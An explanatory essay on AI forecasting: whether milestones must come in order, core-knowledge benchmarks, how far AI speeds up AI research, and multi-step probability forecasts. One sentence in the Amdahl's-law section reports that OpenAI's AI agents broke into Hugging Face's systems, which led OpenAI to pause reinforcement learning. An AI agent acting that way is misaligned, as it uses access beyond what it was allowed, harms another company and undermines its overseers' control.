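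The gap has widened since. In the 2016 survey, the experts gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would routinely think of and prove new theorems worth publishing in top journals. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved an open problem posed by Paul Erdős more or less on its own, and AI systems have produced harder proofs since then. Programmers now give coding agents work that would take a person hours.

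At a summit in India in early 2026, LeCun pointed to the same contrast, asking why systems could win mathematical olympiads when there were no domestic robots, and no cars that could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is still "missing something big". He also said there were no self-driving cars, which is an exaggeration, since Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But they needed far more than 20 hours of practice, and they drive only in areas the company has prepared for.

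The roboticist Hans Moravec got this order roughly right. He wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought people find walking and seeing easy only because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and probably simpler than it seems.

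There are three ways to explain why advanced reasoning arrived before the skills of a cat or a small child:

- *The order was wrong.* Advanced reasoning does not need those skills, and people thought it did only because children and animals gain them first.
- *Language models took another route.* A machine that learned from its own senses might need to understand objects before it could reason about mathematics. Language models learn from text by people who already understood objects.
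- *The missing skills will block the goal.* AI has gone surprisingly far without them but will not reach human level until it has them.

According to the second explanation, the order of milestones depends on the route taken to reach them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds a version of this view. In an interview with Patel published in October 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that AI developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, meaning digital systems that imitate what people have put on the internet. These systems start from a different place, so there is little reason to expect them to pass the same milestones as a growing animal.

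The explanations lead to different expectations about LeCun's company. If the order depends on the route, a system that learns mainly from video should learn to predict how objects move long before it is any good at mathematics. If the predicted order was simply wrong, the system might gain either ability first. If the missing skills will block the goal, language models should stop improving at some kinds of work that people can do, and systems with world models should overtake them. Nobody has yet built a world-model system capable enough to test these expectations.

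### Testing for basic knowledge

The view that missing skills will block the goal assumes that AI still lacks those skills and can't reach human level without them. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the first assumption. The researchers tested 12 abilities that children gain at different ages in models that take in pictures or video as well as text. Their framework comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into stages.

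The researchers wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions. In one type, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them, and the model has to say where the ball is. They tested 230 models on the questions, using 11 prompts. The table gives simple averages of the scores they published for people and for two of OpenAI's models.

| Stage of childhood | Number of abilities | Example | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
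| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infancy | 5 | Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| Middle childhood | 4 | Seeing things from someone else's position | 86% | 57% | 71% |
| Adolescence | 3 | Working out how a machine will behave | 87% | 87% | 90% |

Both models match people on the abilities that children gain last and do much worse on the earlier ones. Larger models also improved less on seven of the nine earlier abilities than on the later ones, and they got worse at seeing things from another position.

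To test whether models were relying on shortcuts, Li and colleagues made 45 pairs of questions with the same wording but opposite correct answers. One question is about a bridge that looks narrower in the distance. A model that has learned from many similar pictures might answer that the bridge is the same width throughout, even for a bridge that really does get narrower. A model that understands the scene should get both right. Most models scored above chance but below people on both versions, and almost none did equally well on the two.

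These are good reasons to think that models of that time lacked some basic understanding, but the pattern has exceptions. Six of the eight reasoning models in the published table did much better at seeing from another position than at working out what somebody wants, supposedly the more advanced skill. QVQ-72B-Preview, for example, scored 83% on the first and 31% on the second. The models may also have some of the knowledge but struggle to use it, since a short description of the concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than six percentage points.

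The test is weaker evidence about whether the missing skills will hold AI back. Li and colleagues found that scores on three of the infant abilities were only weakly related to scores on most of the later ones. They take this to mean that the models' advanced abilities lack a proper foundation, but we would also expect this result if those abilities didn't need that foundation. If an advanced ability required an earlier one, models with the advanced ability should also have the earlier one.

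Li and colleagues also found that models with better scores on most of the basic abilities did better on 26 public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that benchmark performance depends on those abilities, because a developer with more money and better data is likely to make a model that scores higher on both.

The researchers consider the objection that a machine might reach general intelligence without human-like basic knowledge. They reply that such knowledge may reflect principles that all intelligent creatures share, in which case other routes would produce it too. This reply doesn't support the case for a barrier, because developers don't need to build basic knowledge first if every successful route produces it along the way.

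The models are also old for this field. The newest came out around early 2025, about a year and a half before this report. In January 2026, a different group released *BabyVision*, a similar test with 388 questions about simple visual skills. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then two months old, scored 49.7%, which was lower than typical six-year-olds, while adults scored 94.1%. So the weakness lasted at least until the end of 2025, while models were improving rapidly in mathematics. Neither test covers the strongest models of late 2026.

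The second explanation fits this evidence best. Language models have got further without a child's basic skills than most people would have expected from LeCun's or Brooks's arguments. They have done so in areas with plenty of written material to learn from and answers that are easy to check. It is not yet known whether they can do the rest of people's intellectual work without those skills.

### The agents that came too early

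An OpenAI project is perhaps the best evidence that AI developers sometimes have to build capabilities in order. In 2016 the company released Universe, software that let an AI agent use a computer by looking at the screen and operating the keyboard and mouse. Karpathy worked on an agent that was meant to operate web pages. He told Patel that this was "way too early" and that the team should not have been working on it.

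The agents learned by reinforcement learning, and they almost never did anything that earned a reward. Suppose that a task takes 20 correct actions in a row. An agent that chooses at random among ten actions each time will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it already has a good idea of what to do and chooses correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in

0.9²⁰ = 12%

of attempts, which gives the training plenty to reward. Today's computer-using agents start with that advantage because developers build them on language models, which have read countless descriptions of web pages and how people use them. Karpathy concludes that "you have to get the language model first".

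Patel raises an objection that he attributes to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection is that animals learn to act in the world without language, so a machine should be able to as well. Karpathy answers that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth because evolution has already built most of what it needs. He calls pretraining a "crappy" version of evolution that developers can carry out. He thinks an agent needs a good starting point, and that training on internet text is the practical way to provide one.

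Universe doesn't cleanly test whether agents needed language models, because other things also changed between 2016 and 2025. Computers became much more powerful, researchers invented the transformer and improved reinforcement learning, and companies began to spend billions of dollars. More computing power alone probably wouldn't have made the early agents succeed. If an agent choosing at random needed 10²⁰ attempts to succeed, making a million times as many attempts as the early agents did would hardly help. But real agents don't have to choose at random, and researchers can also reward partial success, so agents could need fewer attempts.

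Human demonstrations were another way to give agents a good starting point. In 2022 Peter Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent on about 2.4 million recorded demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. It matched people's average performance on very simple web tasks without starting from a large language model. This suggests that the agents needed some source of prior knowledge, but not necessarily a language model. For the varied tasks that people want done on real websites, though, collecting enough demonstrations might have been impractical, and a language model may have been the only feasible source.

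Karpathy also thinks the whole period when AI laboratories focused on games was a misstep. He may be too harsh, because OpenAI developed a reinforcement learning method called PPO in 2017, used it to train agents for the game Dota 2, and later used it to train the language models that led to ChatGPT. The agents came too early to be useful, but developers kept some of what they learned.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people tried to build agents too soon. He says that once the groundwork exists, the capabilities that depend on it tend to come quickly and with little extra work. But he also thinks a determined effort can get well beyond what the groundwork would normally allow, even if it eventually stalls. If he is right, the language model is less a strict requirement for agents than a way to save an enormous amount of work.

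### Why one scale always gives an order

Within the family of language models, milestones do tend to arrive in a regular order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the model's score is

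score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

If three benchmarks have difficulties of 120, 135 and 150, and α is 0.2 for all of them, a model with a capability of 135 scores 95% on the easiest, 50% on the middle one and 5% on the hardest. As models improve, they will always pass the three benchmarks in that order. But the formula doesn't make a model's score on one benchmark depend on its score on another. Under the formula, a model's scores on the two harder benchmarks would be the same even if developers had never trained it on anything like the easiest.

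A high jumper clears 1.4 metres at a younger age than 1.6 metres, but she doesn't need to have cleared the lower bar to clear the higher one. Stronger legs and better technique improve both jumps. In AI, more computing power and better data could likewise improve many abilities at once.

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analyzed the scores of many language models on common benchmarks and found that one underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the differences between models. This is enough to explain much of the regularity in benchmark results. If a model that is better at one test is usually better at the others, models will appear to pass almost any set of tests in a fixed order. A forecaster can use that order to guess which test similar models will pass next, but it doesn't show which abilities they need to pass it.

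Even the order of milestones may depend on the score that counts as passing. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty (D) of 130 and an α of 0.05, while benchmark B has a difficulty of 135 and an α of 0.3. Models reach 50% on A first. But reaching 80% takes a capability of D + ln(4)/α, which is about 158 for A and 140 for B, so models reach 80% on B first.

A single scale also works best for systems of the same kind taking similar tests. Epoch's index uses tests that a model can take on a computer, so it excludes folding laundry. If it included laundry, whoever assigned the difficulty levels would have trouble deciding whether to rank it as easier than a school essay, as the researchers of 2016 did, or harder than the Putnam.

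## Whether faster research can shorten the sequence

Even if people can't skip any of the steps to a hard goal, they may not have to spend years on each one. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so later steps could take less time than earlier ones. The time saved depends on what a step involves besides thinking.

### Thinking and testing

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues against the idea that an AI smarter than any person would cure cancer and ageing almost at once. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting more data takes experiments, and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. Some experiments also need a machine that doesn't exist yet.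 Kelly says that physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run much faster than the process it models, but somebody still has to check it against that process.

Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed up science but denies that the results would be instant. He mocks a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins that quickly, which has made many experiments unnecessary. But to learn how, it needed about 170,000 shapes that biologists had measured over several decades.

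The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument about inventions in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. A chess program can look dozens of moves ahead because it has the exact rules, but inventors have to build something to find out whether it works. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee put this objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who replied that a smarter designer could choose a design that needs less testing, much as Lego bricks click into place without careful measurement. Engineers already do this to some extent by adding safety margins, as DuPont did when it gave the Hanford reactor spare fuel channels. But a safety margin helps only if it covers what goes wrong, and the designers of the Millennium Bridge left none for the sideways force of footsteps because they hadn't thought of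 it.

### Faster experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but lists four ways to speed them up. Researchers can run each one faster, get more information from each one, run many at once, and choose better ones. The essay describes a laboratory machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A machine that could do the same with filaments would have covered nearly all of Edison's list in a single run. Edison could have tested most of the materials in any order, so his search is a weak example for Lee.

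Running experiments at the same time helps much less when later ones depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that take a week each. One team working alone would need about 19 years. If none of the experiments depends on another, 1,000 teams could finish in a week. But if the experiments fall into 50 rounds of 20, and researchers need the results of one round to plan the next, the project takes 50 weeks with either 20 teams or 1,000. To finish sooner, the researchers have to find quicker experiments or choose experiments well enough to need fewer rounds.

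Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the need to complete steps in order "serial dependence". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that powerful AI could speed up biology about tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks most of the major discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AI researchers could work on them in parallel. But he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments take a fixed time and researchers have to repeat the cycle of designing and testing at least a few times.

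His evidence includes CRISPR, a gene-editing method that came from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that part of the immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. *Think Twice* points out that people had lenses for well over a thousand years before anyone built a microscope. These delays seem to have come more from a lack of ideas than a lack of experiments, so better thinking might have shortened them. However, the missing idea is easy to see in hindsight, whereas an AI at the time would have had to pick it out from many others that led nowhere.

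Amodei lists several things that limit what intelligence can do, and thinks people can get around some of them in time.

| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the physical world | Animal experiments can take months | Find tests on cells that replace some of them |
| Missing data | Particle physicists can't tell which theories are right | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
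| Unpredictability | The paths of three bodies that orbit each other | Very little |
| Laws and habits | Clinical trials of new drugs | Improve the trials or make some of them unnecessary |
| Laws of physics | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

AI research should run into fewer of these limits than biology does. Most of its experiments are computer programs, so researchers don't have to wait for anything to grow, and they can copy a successful experiment exactly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress in AI as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It quotes Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI can increasingly do the perspiration. Lee quotes the same line to argue that inventions will still need a lot of slow human work. Both can be right, because Edison had to make physical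 bulbs, while Anthropic's work is mostly code.

But AI research still needs chips and electricity, and large training runs still take time. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would eventually run out of improvements they could make to software alone. To keep growing, they would need more chips and power stations, and robots to build them. Even so, she doubts that physical obstacles would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

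### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose a stage of AI development takes 100 weeks. Researchers spend 20 of those weeks waiting for training runs or physical tests, and AI can speed up the other 80, so f is 0.8.

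| Speed-up of the other work | Length of the stage | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 60 weeks | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 28 weeks | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 weeks | 4.8 times |
| No limit | 20 weeks | 5 times |

However fast the other work becomes, the stage can't go more than five times as fast unless the 20 weeks of waiting also shrink. If the other work went ten times as fast, the stage would take 28 weeks and waiting would take up 71% of it, so researchers would have a good reason to shorten the wait. They might halve it by buying more chips, testing ideas on smaller models or running several tests at once. The stage would then take 18 weeks, and the limit would rise from five times to ten.

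Once Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing much more code, the bottleneck shifted from writing code to reviewing it, because human reviewers couldn't keep up. The company now has Claude check every change as well, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Waiting times can also grow. If the next model needs a training run twice as long, the 28-week stage becomes 48 weeks. Developers may also need more time for safety checks as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Faster research doesn't shorten a pause like this unless it also helps people make the models safe.

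### What the laboratories report

OpenAI plans this work in stages. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

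OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition and judged the result itself. In its own data, people still had to step in to help the system at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In August, OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 workdays of agent time for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

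Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from 0, where people work without AI, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did large parts of the work on more than 90% of it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and found no work at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so independent raters might get different numbers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal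 data.

| Measure in 2026 | Result | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
| Output with AI compared with no AI | About 4 times | Anthropic staff, estimating their own output |
| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic |
| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 | OpenAI |
| Overall speed-up of Anthropic's research | Less than 2 times | Anthropic |

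The last row comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says the company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In April, Anthropic had said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

Amdahl's law helps explain how Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. With illustrative speed-ups of ten times for that 26%, 1.5 times for another 64% and none for the last 10%, the research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

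Kwa (2026) tries to work out the speed-up from the amount of code. Thomas Kwa is a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI systems, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. He assumes that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time on code. If they always needed code and other work in the same proportions, their total output could at most double, and so could their code. They wrote eight times as much, so they must have changed the mix of work, for example by running analyses that they would once have skipped. Kwa's simplest model, which allows for this, gives

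8^0.5 = 2.8 times

as much research per person. He lowers this to about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

A laboratory's progress also depends on its computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula in which

overall speed-up = (speed-up per researcher)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

If each researcher gets 2.5 times as much done with the same chips, the laboratory moves about 1.7 times as fast. To double its pace, each researcher would need to get 3.5 times as much done. Kwa's estimate therefore fits Anthropic's statement, but it could be too high. AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same job, and staff may write code that adds little because writing code has become so easy.

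The staff's estimate of four times is probably the least reliable figure in the table. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a previous Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

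### Questions without a score

Some of the best evidence from outside the AI laboratories comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

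At Anthropic, Claude's agents outperformed two researchers on the question of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance that a method closed. The researchers closed about 23% in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

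The results may differ because Anthropic's agents had a score to improve and the agents in the other study did not. If so, AI will shorten the parts of a stage where people already know what success looks like more than the parts where they have to decide what to try. Two papers are a small sample, though, and their authors may have been strict with answers that differed from their own. The agents may also improve quickly. Anthropic showed Claude 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and the share of cases where Claude suggested a better next step rose from 51% to 64% in about five months. But when the researcher had made a good choice, Claude did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both tests.

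### Whether each step speeds up the next

If better AI makes the research itself faster, each stage could be shorter than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would continue even if developers stopped adding people and chips. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. The condition is

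a + b × c > 1.

Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. This directly changes the speed of further improvement by a%, where a is usually well below 1 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The rise also makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up improvement by b%.

If the total is 0.9, doubling the efficiency makes improvement 2^0.9 = 1.87 times as fast. The next doubling is twice as large in absolute terms, so it takes about 7% longer than the last. If the total is 1.1, the next doubling takes about 7% less time, and later ones keep getting shorter.

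Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%.

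Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself now but has been getting stronger. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it may be too high if AI helps less with the rest of the research. The figure could also fall if laboratories run short of experimental computing power, good data or human judgement. Stages can still get shorter while the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, because developers keep buying more chips.

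### Shortening a step and skipping it

Faster research shortens a stage when people still do everything in it but do it sooner. It removes a stage only if they can reach the next one without it, as when a simulation is good enough to replace a test flight. The difference matters more as research speeds up. Suppose that a goal requires five stages in a row, each with eight months of research and two months of waiting. At the old pace they take 50 months. If the research takes half as long in each stage as in the one before, they take

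10 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 25.5 months.

The developers still go through all five stages, and waiting takes up 80% of the last one. A sixth stage would take at least two months however clever the AI was, so the number of stages still limits how soon the developers can finish.

The time that faster research saves also depends on whether the stages have to come in order. Suppose three achievements take ten months each. If all three are necessary but none depends on another, a laboratory with enough AI researchers and chips could work on them at the same time and finish in ten months. If each depends on the one before, they take 30 months, and extra researchers can help only by reducing the time each achievement takes. AI that is easy to copy should therefore save the most time when the named-steps claim is true but the fixed-order claim is false.

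OpenAI's two goals, an AI intern and then an automated researcher, come in a natural order, since a system that can run a whole research project can presumably do most of the smaller tasks within it. The intern may help people build the automated researcher, which would shorten the second stage. But this wouldn't show that the intern was a prerequisite, because OpenAI's human researchers might have built the automated researcher without it, though it would have taken them longer.

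## How required steps change a forecast

Two people can agree that a goal will take ten years on average but disagree about whether it could happen in the next two if one thinks it needs a single breakthrough and the other thinks it needs five smaller ones in a row.

### Steps in series and in parallel

The simplest model of a breakthrough gives it the same chance of happening every month, however long people have already waited. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. If the average wait is m years, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m).

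When k such steps have to follow one another, and each takes m years on average, the total time has a gamma distribution. Writing x for t/m, the chance of finishing all k steps within t years is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

For five steps that average two years each, the chance of finishing within two years is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.4%.

A single step that averages ten years has an 18% chance of happening within two.

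| Time allowed | One step (average 10 years) | Five steps in series (2 years each) | The same five steps in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 18% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 5 years | 39% | 11% | 65% |
| 10 years | 63% | 56% | 97% |
| 20 years | 86% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The sequence makes a very early finish unlikely because all five steps would have to go quickly. It also makes a very late finish less likely because quick steps usually make up for slow ones, whereas nothing can make up for a long wait on a single step. The forecaster who believes in five steps should therefore be more confident than the other both that the goal is at least a few years away and that it will happen within 20 years.

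If all five steps are necessary but people can work on them at the same time, they only have to wait for the slowest. With five steps under way, the first takes 2/5 of a year on average, the next another 2/4, and so on. The average total is

2/5 + 2/4 + 2/3 + 2/2 + 2/1 = 4.6 years.

This is less than half the time that the same steps take in series.

The table assumes that the lengths of the steps are independent, but a shortage of chips or money could slow them all. If the five steps in series all average one year or all average three years, with equal probability, the average total is still ten years. However, the chance of finishing within two years rises from 0.4% to 2.7%, and the chance of finishing within 20 years falls from 97% to 90%. Faster research could also make the later steps shorter than the earlier ones, within the limit set by Amdahl's law.

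The two forecasters should also react differently to news. Under the exponential model, the forecaster waiting for one breakthrough still expects to wait ten more years after ten years of failure. The forecaster who has seen three of five steps completed expects to wait four more years, and puts the chance of reaching the goal within two years at 26%.

### When a step may not be needed

People are rarely certain that a step is necessary, and a small doubt can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Suppose someone is 70% sure that AI needs a certain ability before it can reach a goal. If it does, she gives the goal a 5% chance of happening within five years. If it doesn't, she gives it 40%. Her overall forecast should be

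0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 3.5% + 12% = 15.5%.

If she treated the step as certainly required, her forecast would be 5%, about a third of the correct 15.5%. More than three-quarters of the 15.5% comes from the possibility that the step isn't required.

If five years pass without success, her confidence that the step is necessary should rise only from 70% to about 79%, because the goal would probably have taken longer than five years even if the step were unnecessary.

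### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made the best-known forecast that multiplies the probabilities of steps together. They wrote it in 2023 for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They estimated the chance of each of ten events, assuming the earlier ones had gone well.

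| Event by 2043 | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause too long a delay, for instance by advising people to stop | 90% |
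| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The result is low partly because the contest's definition of AGI was demanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to mean that AI must both match human costs and already be in large-scale use. They expected amazing progress that would fall short of that standard.

The third event has the lowest probability. The paper estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. It expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. Human-level AI would then meet the cost target only if it needed roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation, which the paper considered possible but unlikely.

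Only the first five events are achievements. The other five are about avoiding delays, which matter because of the deadline. A war could prevent transformative AI by 2043 without making it impossible, much as Kennedy's deadline added requirements to the Moon landing. The first five events alone have a combined chance of about 1%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For ten events to have a combined chance of 10%, their individual chances would need to average about 79%. Small errors also compound. If ten events each have an 80% chance but a cautious forecaster gives each 70%, the combined estimate falls from 11% to 3%.

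### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's original figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

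Yudkowsky objects to three things that people do when they use this method:

- They don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has won in several states is probably stronger than he seemed beforehand, so his chances in the later stages should rise too.
- They avoid very high probabilities for fear of being overconfident. They can then make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.
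- They treat a stage as necessary when there is another way to reach the goal.

He concludes that people shouldn't use the method at all. This seems too strong, because the rule behind it is correct:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that businesses often use the same method to estimate how many people will complete every step of a purchase. He says it works fairly well for them, and better than guessing the total. He wanted to see more examples before deciding that the method usually gives bad estimates. Businesses have an advantage over AI forecasters, though, because they can count how many earlier customers completed each step.

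*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake: listing many ways for something to happen can make it seem too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 18%. Someone who considers 10% a cautious guess for each route will get about 65%. Critics who say that a forecast leaves out other routes should therefore name those routes and estimate how likely each one is to work.

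### When one success makes up for another failure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and argued they had avoided it. They kept their steps general so that none would depend on a particular design. They also changed their estimates to fit a world in which AI was progressing well. For example, they assumed companies would build chip factories and power stations much faster than they do today, but expected more regulation and a higher risk of war.

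The most detailed criticism of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* appears in the essay's online discussion. One critic argued that the forecast treated several things as separate requirements when success in one could make up for failure in another. For example, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and a very capable AI might do useful work with existing robots.

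The critic illustrated this with a sum of five quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but their sum has a 50% chance of being above average because high values can offset low ones. If human-level AI depends on such a sum, multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer even when each probability accounts for the earlier steps.

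Sanders replied that their estimates did account for the earlier steps. He also said that the figures for wars and pandemics were the chances that these events wouldn't delay transformative AI past 2043, not the chances that they wouldn't happen. In their view, if transformative AI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive close to that date, so even a modest delay could push it past the deadline.

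This answer is consistent, but it makes the last five estimates depend on the first five being low. If the technology were likely to be ready by 2033, most wars or depressions would not delay it past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers, but a reader who raises the first five estimates should also raise the last five, or the result will be too low.

Another critic said that the list included events that could delay AI but none that could speed it up. He suggested adding an international race, a large investment boom and an expensive early AI that makes important discoveries. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. If each had a 1% chance, it would rise to about 3%. Sanders accepted that including such events would give much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so".

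The 0.4% is therefore not a reliable estimate, although the essay makes a good case that cheap, widespread AI requires more than clever software. Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. If it speeds it up a lot, several of the steps could become easier together.

### When nobody knows how many steps remain

Adding required steps doesn't always make a goal less likely by a given date. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson, tried to estimate when AGI would arrive without judging how close researchers were. It treated each year since 1956, when AI became a field of research, as an attempt that might have succeeded. Each failure makes success in the next year seem slightly less likely.

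In his central version of this calculation, the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the first year and 1 in 301 in the second, if the first failed. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (300 + n + m − 1).

There were 65 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was therefore 16/380, or 4.2%. (After Davidson also allowed for the growing number of researchers and amount of computing power, his central estimate was about 8%.)

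He then supposed that AGI required several independent achievements, each with its own chance of success. He set these chances so that the probability of AGI within the first 100 years stayed at about 25%.

| Required achievements | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% |

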